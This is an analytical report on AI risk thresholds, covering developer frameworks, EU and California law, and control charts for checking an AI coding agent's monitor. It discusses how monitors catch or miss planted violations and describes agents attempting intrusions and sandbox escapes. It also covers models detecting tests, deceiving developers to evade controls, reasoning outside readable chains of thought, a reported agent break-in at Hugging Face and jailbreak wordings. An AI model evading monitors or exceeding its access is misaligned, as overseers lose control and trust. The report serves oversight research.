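British nuclear regulators put less weight on a single number. They consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Behrens and Özcan add that the regulator judges each plant individually. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three matters less under this system, because the operator has the same duty across most of the range.

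The coding agent's company can partly copy the engineers' method. It can count attempted intrusions, plant violations to test the monitor, and stage escapes from the isolated environment, all with far fewer than 300 million sessions. But engineers designed a reactor's parts and know how they connect. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers lack this knowledge about their systems, because training fits billions of parameters to data without anyone specifying what each should do. They say every industry they compared also supplements its probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events, and they want research into AI systems that could support similar guarantees.

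### Adapting people and changing models

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure and that future use will resemble the trials. Neither assumption is safe when people are trying to make a system fail. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that detects phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to steal passwords. The attackers use what they learn from their first hundred failures in the next attempt. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

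Suppose a system passes three million trials drawn from ordinary use. Someone then finds a way of wording requests that defeats its safeguards half the time, and posts it online. If a thousand people each try it ten times, they cause 5,000 failures. Over 100 million sessions, that is 50 times the rate the trials seemed to rule out. The rate was calculated correctly, but the trials were drawn from use before anyone had found this wording.

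The system itself changes too. Miranda Bogen, in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI regulation with the control of toxic substances, but notes that the physics of radiation is stable, while minor tweaks to an AI model can meaningfully change how safe it is. If the coding agent's company updates its model every month, each version handles about 8.3 million sessions. A month with no serious intrusions bounds the rate at 3 in 8.3 million sessions, which allows up to 36 serious intrusions over a year of 100 million sessions. The company could combine data from several months only if it had reason to believe the updates hadn't changed the risk. Tests before release don't fully solve this, partly because some models can recognize when someone is testing them.

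The company can watch the earlier steps on the path to harm, where events are common. If a new version attempts intrusions a hundred times as often, the company will probably see the increase in the monitor's log within days, long before anyone could detect a change in the number of serious intrusions. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. A company can use this data to revise its estimate with every new version, but the estimate still depends on the assumed steps between a near miss and a disaster.

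### Harm compared with what?

For harms that already happen without AI, such as criminal hacking, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to some baseline. They want to measure this increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues report that different developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If the baseline includes recent models, it rises as those models add risk. Suppose a rule lets each new coding agent add at most one expected serious intrusion a year to the level with existing agents. Ten successive agents could each add 0.9 and pass, together adding nine expected intrusions a year.

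Counting competitors' future models also lets a company argue that its rivals will soon create the same risk anyway. Every company can then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Some older rules avoid the upward drift. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If every new system passes this test, the risk per system doesn't rise. Food regulators instead use the acceptable daily intake to cap a person's total intake from all crops. An AI regulator could similarly cap the total harm from all coding agents, but it would then have to divide the allowance among companies.

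A regulator could also fix the baseline at a past date, such as the year before coding agents went on sale. That would stop the baseline drifting, but the comparison would become more speculative every year, because attackers, defences and the number of computers would all change for other reasons.

### Who estimates the risk and who accepts it

AI companies currently make many of these choices themselves, and experts mostly think they shouldn't make them alone. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were among 379 they had invited, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers outside it. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One question, covering thresholds of every kind, was who should set them:

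| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last rating was the lowest in the survey. Respondents also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods of estimating risk don't exist (1.23). They agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but their average rating for making the thresholds a strict rule was exactly zero.

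They gave weaker support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56). On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, respondents from the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Schuett is an author of both the survey and the paper that recommends this approach. The survey included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

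Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Who should estimate the risk is a separate question. Bogen bases her answer on American chemical regulation in the 1970s and early 1980s, when federal agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions. Industry and public interest groups both sued.

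In 1983 the National Research Council published a report, now known as the Red Book, that clearly separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. When the same people do both, they can shape the estimate to suit the policy they want and present the policy as if science required it. Bogen sees the same danger when an AI developer declares a model fit for release, because outsiders often can't tell how much the choice of tests determined the conclusion. She wants companies and governments to state openly how much risk they are accepting on other people's behalf.

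The distinction is hard to maintain, as her own examples show. Studies at high doses don't establish what happens at low ones, so assessors must assume a relationship, and their choice can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Bogen says the order wasn't based on new data about health effects. Politicians can change an estimate this way without announcing that they will tolerate more cancer.

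For the coding agent, analysts could report that they expect 3 to 40 serious intrusions a year, depending on whether the attempts that evade the monitor are also the most likely to escape. They could publish their assumption about this and the evidence for it. Someone other than the company would then decide how many intrusions to tolerate, and whether to judge the agent by the low estimate or the high one.

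## Which kinds of threshold do AI developers and laws use now?

The leading AI developers and the lawmakers who regulate them in Europe and California name harms, sometimes with exact figures, but they usually act on other criteria, such as how capable a model is, how much computing went into training it, or whether a deadline has passed. None of them has said how many serious intrusions, deaths or disasters a year they would accept.

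Developers publish frameworks that explain how they will handle severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its third major version, last amended in July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

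Two laws apply to these companies in December 2026: the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The EU law comes with a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to demonstrate compliance.

| What it measures | Where | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer notifies the European Commission |
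| Training compute | SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The law covers the model |
| Capability | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "High" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
| Capability | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, "Critical" | New exploits for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
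| Capability | Anthropic | Models able to "fully substitute" for its research staff | Listed safety measures, and delay in some circumstances |
| Capability | Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | A review of safeguards before release |
| Strength of safeguards | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release can go ahead |
| Strength of safeguards | Anthropic | Its own testers beat outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its safeguards | None, as this is a public goal |
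| Harm | SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large developers must address the risk in a published framework |
| Harm | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk above "acceptable" levels | No deployment without further safeguards |
| Procedure | SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | The developer must have reported it to the state |
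| Procedure | Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | A new report |

### Compute decides who has duties

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers have any duties. A developer above the European threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In California, a developer above the threshold has to publish a framework only if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

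Training compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the legal compute thresholds. Compute also doesn't measure whether developers can control a model, and neither does a score on a hacking test.

### Two definitions of harm, one set of capability thresholds

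OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has to comply with California's law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

The capability thresholds barely change between the two frameworks. For biological and chemical weapons, both set a threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Both set a higher threshold where a model helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human help. The wording of these thresholds is almost identical in both frameworks, as is the wording of the top cybersecurity thresholds.

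If OpenAI had derived these thresholds from a tolerated amount of harm, cutting that amount a hundredfold should have moved at least one of them. OpenAI may have had good reason to leave them unchanged. OpenAI (2026) describes the newer framework as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulations, and a model that helps novices make biological weapons may be too dangerous under either definition. But in that case, the harm figure only determines which dangers OpenAI tests for, and OpenAI sets each threshold by making a judgement about capability.

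Google DeepMind's thresholds have the same structure. The company defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards, but it tests for what the model is able to do.

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm, the harm would be new, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Past deployments offer little information about harms that have never happened, and a company can't responsibly wait for the first case when it might kill thousands. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also uses novelty to distinguish its two capability levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones.

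A developer can also act on a capability threshold before it has proof that a model meets it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It did not conclude that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A harm limit would have given OpenAI a comparable signal only if its risk estimate had been good enough to reflect the same test results.

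But capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic has since rewritten that threshold more than once. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

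If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look normal, and Anthropic would not consider this part of the threshold crossed. The company argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some thresholds in these frameworks depend on how an AI system is used as well as on what it can do. Anthropic has one for systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. A model could cross this threshold because its users gave it more access, with no change in its test scores.

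OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts a model in the top tier for loss of control when monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A better monitor could therefore take the same model out of the tier. This criterion comes close to a process threshold, although OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and sets no minimum catch rate.

### How good do the safeguards have to be?

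The frameworks are vague about what counts as adequate safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards for a "High" model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because an outsider could check whether a monitor caught 95% of planted violations but would struggle to check whether a company had sufficiently minimized a risk.

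Anthropic used to list specific controls for each capability level. It now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models, because it can't yet predict which tests and safeguards they will need. For each threshold, it recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

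A few of Anthropic's plans are more specific. It promises to keep the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first generation. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for flaws. Someone could check this by comparing what the two groups find, but if Anthropic's testers fell short, the company would only have missed a goal.

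OpenAI's firmest rules about control are outside its frameworks. For example, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. The company is also drafting guidelines for safety cases, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits in December 2026, with conditions based on monitorability.

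### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked much like a limit. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each level of capability had corresponding safeguards, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put them in place.

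The rewrite of 24 February separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, or has one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
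- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it will still maintain its existing protections against such weapons.

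The promises also don't commit Anthropic to delay if it and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model and one rival has weak safeguards, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This may be the most dangerous of the likely situations. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so.

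Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main reason for dropping the unconditional commitment is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers, so if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

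The argument has some force, because a pause by one company prevents little harm if its customers move to a more dangerous product. But it is an argument from marginal risk, and every competitor can make it at the same time. Anthropic has added some protection against this. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company must analyse the total risk that remains after its safeguards as well as the risk it adds, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

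People still disagree about how firm the old commitment was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company to the mast. Whatever the employees meant, outsiders had been treating it as a limit. Much of what replaced the old commitment consists of goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets safety targets, which it says "are not hard commitments", and publicly grades its own progress.

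### How reviewers scored the frameworks

Two months before the rewrite, reviewers from SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

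One group of criteria covered whether a company states how much risk it will tolerate and translates this into key risk indicators and key control indicators. The median score on these criteria was 17%. Combining the best practice on each criterion would score only 39%, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 75% for governance. The reviewers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

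Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The reviewers argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company doesn't state one, but that outsiders can't easily examine an unstated tolerance or notice when it loosens. They also criticize companies for measuring risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's new commitments on delay depend heavily on such comparisons.

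The scores are better evidence of what the companies' documents left out in 2025 than of how safe any company is. The reviewers graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and scoring required judgement. Their criteria follow the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos worked on both the framework and the review, so a low score partly reflects how far a document departs from the reviewers' own proposal. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

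### What the harm figures do in law

The reviewers' findings matter more now that laws rely on these frameworks. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes the most precise harm figures in the table. It counts serious injuries as well as deaths, whereas OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only fatalities. The figures determine which risks a large developer must address in its framework. The law sets no maximum probability for an incident of this scale and does not forbid a company to release a model that might cause one.

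They also apply to one incident at a time. Suppose the coding agent caused 40 serious intrusions a year, each costing $10 million. The total would be $400 million, and no single intrusion would come near $1 billion. Even 1,000 such intrusions, costing $10 billion in total, would fall outside the definition unless a court treated them as one incident.

Under California's law, a covered developer must set and publish its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow the framework that contains them. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a court would not necessarily examine the company's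 best-known promises.

The European rules also begin with the harms to be limited, then set thresholds based on capability. Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must normally define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It can add estimates of risk. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and must not proceed if it isn't.

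The Code leaves the developer to define "acceptable". In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't quantify those levels. It does promise to document why it accepts a risk and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. For the coding agent, one such condition could be a fall in the monitor's catch rate. OpenAI would then have a process threshold, though the Code doesn't ask for one by name.

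### Deadlines, incidents and emergency halts

Procedural duties are the easiest to check because they often set a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline in its own policy. It said that the delay had allowed better tests and that the risk was minimal, and it extended the interval to six months. Loosening the threshold may have been sensible, since rushed tests are worse, but the company made that choice itself.

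Both jurisdictions set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The EU Code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the kind of harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Three of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth applies, even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law can therefore respond to a failure of control before anyone gets hurt, but only if the developer notices the deception.

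California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also focused on failures of control rather than the number of people harmed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The same month, a California state agency proposed letting officials order a halt to a dangerous model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, pending court review. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

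The proposal is not binding, and the state has no such power unless the legislature grants it. The proposal includes no probability or casualty figure, so officials would have to judge what counts as imminent. To help them, licensed independent organisations would test models continuously against mandatory standards and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could then learn that a monitor had stopped working even if the company did not tell them.

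## How would a threshold that detects control failure work for an AI system?

To report that a monitor has stopped working, a company has to define "working" in numbers and keep testing for it. Food producers have done this for decades under HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), and manufacturers use statistical control charts to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. An AI company could combine the two methods in six steps: choose a control, prove that it works, record how much its results normally vary, set the value that triggers an alarm, keep sampling the results, and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm.

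HACCP dates from the 1960s, when the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army on meals for astronauts. Testing finished meals used up the food and could still miss a rare contaminated portion, so Pillsbury controlled the production steps instead. Under HACCP, a producer identifies the steps essential for preventing a hazard and sets a critical limit for each.

A common critical limit for pasteurizing milk is 72°C for at least 15 seconds. A sensor measures the temperature continuously, and if the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back for reheating. Milk that reached only 71°C might well be harmless, but it still breaches the limit, which makes this a process threshold. The US Department of Agriculture required HACCP plans from Supreme Beef and other meat plants.

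### Choosing a control and proving that it works

For the company with the coding agent, the monitor is an easier control to start with than the isolated environment. Staff can test the monitor hundreds of times a week with simulated violations that put nobody at risk, and if it gets worse, they know what to repair.

Proving that a monitor works is harder than proving that pasteurization works. Microbiologists have measured how quickly heat kills the bacteria in milk, and the relationship is the same in every dairy. There is no comparable law for monitors, so the company has to rely on trials. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of planted violations, which only just meets the minimum in Mylius's example. A trial with 400 planted violations would estimate the catch rate only to within about two percentage points either way. Estimating it to within half a point would take about 7,300 planted violations.

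The proof also covers only one combination of monitor and model, since monitorability depends on both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls it a "two-sided property". A food producer that changes its recipe or equipment has to check again that its critical limits are adequate, and the coding agent's company would have to do the same whenever it changed the model.

### Recording the normal variation

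Each week the company plants 400 violations and counts how many the monitor catches. If the monitor's true catch rate is 95%, it will catch 380 on average, but the count will vary by chance. If the company opened an investigation whenever the count fell below 380, it would open one in about 44% of the weeks when the monitor was working as usual.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the control chart in the 1920s to deal with this problem in manufacturing. An engineer plots each result in order, then draws a line at the average and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. The engineer treats results between the limits as ordinary variation and looks for a specific cause when a result falls outside them, because ordinary variation rarely produces such a result.

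For a count of successes, the standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tests and p is the chance of success in each:

√(400 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 4.36

Three standard deviations are about 13.1, and 380 − 13.1 = 366.9. The alarm therefore sounds when the monitor catches 366 or fewer.

This formula assumes that the monitor catches or misses each planted violation independently. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 40 scenarios and made ten slight variants of each, and that the monitor always catches either all ten variants of a scenario or none. The standard deviation would then be about 13.8, roughly three times the formula's value, and the alarm at 366 would sound in about 14% of weeks even if nothing had changed. Before relying on the alarm, the company should run the test for some weeks and compare the actual spread of results with the formula's prediction.

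Control charts also have an upper limit, which here is reached when the monitor catches 394 or more planted violations. A result that high might mean the monitor has improved. It might also mean the planted violations have become too familiar, for instance because engineers trained the monitor on old ones, so they no longer accurately measure how well it handles new violations.

### Missed failures and false alarms

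With the alarm at 366, the company would get a false alarm in about 0.2% of weeks, or roughly once in nine years. If the monitor's true catch rate fell to 90%, the alarm would sound in about 86% of weeks, so the company would probably find out at the first test. A fall to 93% is much harder to detect because the alarm would sound in only about 14% of weeks, so the company would wait seven weeks on average for an alarm.

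It could detect small falls sooner by moving the alarm closer to the average, which would cause more false alarms, or by running more tests.

| Planted violations a week | Alarm sounds at | Rate still 95% (false alarm) | Rate falls to 93% | Rate falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 371 or fewer (two standard deviations) | 3% of weeks | 45% of weeks | 98% of weeks |
| 400 | 366 or fewer (three standard deviations) | 0.2% | 14% | 86% |
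| 1,600 | 1,493 or fewer (three standard deviations) | 0.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold set at two standard deviations would give the company one or two false alarms a year. That may be acceptable if each alarm only requires an afternoon of checking. But if every alarm stops the sale of a product with 100 million sessions a year, managers will be tempted to explain alarms away, and if they do so routinely, the threshold will no longer detect control failures.

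A company can reduce this conflict by using both alarms. A result of 371 or fewer could lead to a second test with 400 new violations, and the company would act only if that result was also 371 or fewer. With nothing wrong, it would act in about one in a thousand pairs of tests. At a true rate of 93%, it would act in about 20% of them. This method gives fewer false alarms and detects more real failures than the single alarm at 366, though it sometimes requires a second test.

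Model updates make small falls in the catch rate harder still to detect. If the company replaces its model every month, it gets only about four weekly tests of each version. A version that lowered the catch rate to 93% would have only about a 46% chance of setting off the three-standard-deviation alarm in those four weeks. More often than not, the company would replace that version without learning that it was harder to monitor. The company therefore needs a larger test before each release as well as the weekly tests.

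None of these alarms guarantees that the catch rate is at least 95%, because any decline in a monitor that starts at that minimum takes it below 95%. Dairies deal with this problem by heating milk a little above the critical limit. If the company had a monitor that caught 98%, its three-standard-deviation alarm would be set at 383 catches. It would sound in about 79% of weeks once the rate had fallen to 95%, and in about 0.3% of weeks while the rate was still 98%.

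### Sampling often enough

A weekly total is slow to reveal that a monitor has failed completely. The coding agent has about 1.9 million sessions a week, and if the monitor crashed just after a weekly test, all of the sessions before the next test would go unwatched. If the company spread the 400 planted violations evenly through the week, it would plant one about every 25 minutes, and five misses in a row would be enough to raise the alarm. A monitor with a 95% catch rate would miss five in a row by chance less than once a century, while one that had stopped working would do so in about two hours.

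Complete failures should have their own test because they happen for ordinary reasons, such as someone leaving the monitor off. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The planted violations also have to be a fair sample, so testers should mix them with ordinary sessions, write new ones regularly, and hide them from the engineers who tune the monitor.

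### Fixing the response in advance

Under HACCP, a producer writes down before production starts what staff will do when a reading breaches a critical limit. They must fix the process and decide what to do with the food made since the last good reading. Similarly, when the coding agent's alarm sounds, the company should repair the monitor and then run it over the stored records of every session since the last passing test. But while a dairy can hold back a tank of milk, the company can't undo an intrusion that has already happened.

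The plan should also name the person who can stop the agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined what AI developers and regulators had published about controlling AI agents inside the developers' own companies. They found a named role with the authority to expand deployment, but no one named as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute the agents. The companies may have assigned that authority internally, but outsiders can't check.

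For the coding agent, the plan might look like this:

| Result | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 367 to 371 caught | Second test within a day | Monitoring team |
| 366 or fewer caught | No new sessions until the monitor is repaired and has passed a new test; review of stored sessions | Head of security |
| Five misses in a row | Immediate stop, then the same repair and review | Engineer on duty |

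Writing this down early helps because people judge alarms differently when a pause would cost them money. If staff have already agreed on what 366 means, they don't have to argue about it when that number comes up.

### Is HACCP too simple for catastrophic risks?

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for AI companies, not including HACCP. They say that fault trees and event trees may be too simplistic on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve complex interactions between technical, economic, political and social factors as well as component failure. The same objection applies to HACCP, which works best when a producer can list the hazards and assign each one to a step.

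Catastrophes can have complicated causes, which is a good objection to using HACCP as a company's whole method for assessing catastrophic risk. A list of critical control points would probably leave out competitive pressure, or a monitor and a model that share blind spots. The objection is weaker against using HACCP to check whether one control still works, since catastrophes with complicated causes can still depend on a monitor that got worse without anyone noticing.

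But even a single control can fail in ways that its catch rate doesn't reveal. Carlucci and colleagues warn that delays can make a correct intervention useless, and that ordinary changes in how people work can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent. The coding agent's monitor might catch 95% of planted violations while the staff who handle its alerts take longer to respond every month. The company could track response time on a separate control chart, but only if it anticipated this problem.

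### OpenAI's alert rule

OpenAI published the most detailed real example in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools, for example to run code.

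OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It requires monitoring whenever another model, Astra, runs with tools for any purpose.

Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

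The rule sets two 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

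The best feature of this rule is that it requires a pause unless staff can prove there is no problem, whereas many safety rules require proof of a problem before anything stops. The rule also partly fills the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found earlier in the year, because it names the teams expected to act, though not who decides if they disagree.

One weakness is that the limits allow a slow response. If OpenAI only just meets both, an activity can continue for an hour after the system first flags it, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. Carlucci and colleagues had already questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act.

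Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models being monitored, although the figure varies substantially between workloads. A company would have a clear incentive to use a weaker monitor if that could halve the extra compute, and without a published catch rate, outsiders would not notice the difference.

### What the rule measures

The alert rule applies to individual suspicious events. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes detecting and containing misaligned actions as a "second layer of defense" behind alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. A true alert therefore shows that alignment has failed at least once. The rule is a process threshold for the model's behaviour and the barriers around it.

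Alerts alone don't provide a process threshold for the monitor, because a week without them could also mean that the monitor missed every attempt. OpenAI tests its monitoring with recorded and simulated incidents, but its August post doesn't include a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, or say how often staff have paused an activity because of an alert. OpenAI promised another post with more details of the system.

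OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, one success in one trial is statistically consistent with a catch rate as low as 5%.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much under a rule with a 30-minute deadline. Suppose the coding agent attempts 10,000 intrusions in its 100 million sessions a year, and the monitor catches 95% of the attempts. If the monitor also flags one innocent session in a thousand, the company gets about 9,500 true alerts and 100,000 false ones a year, or roughly 270 false alerts a day. Staff would either pause innocent work constantly or learn to dismiss alerts quickly, which would undermine the rule.

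### Monitorability as a condition for more capable models

OpenAI has also proposed using monitorability to decide how capable the industry's models may become. The concern behind this proposal dates from at least a year earlier, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to read a model's reasoning a safety opportunity that may be fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

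OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines two indirect signs that monitoring will get harder: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which is all a chain-of-thought monitor can read, and how far it can control what it writes there. The researchers found that better text prediction and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write in it. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

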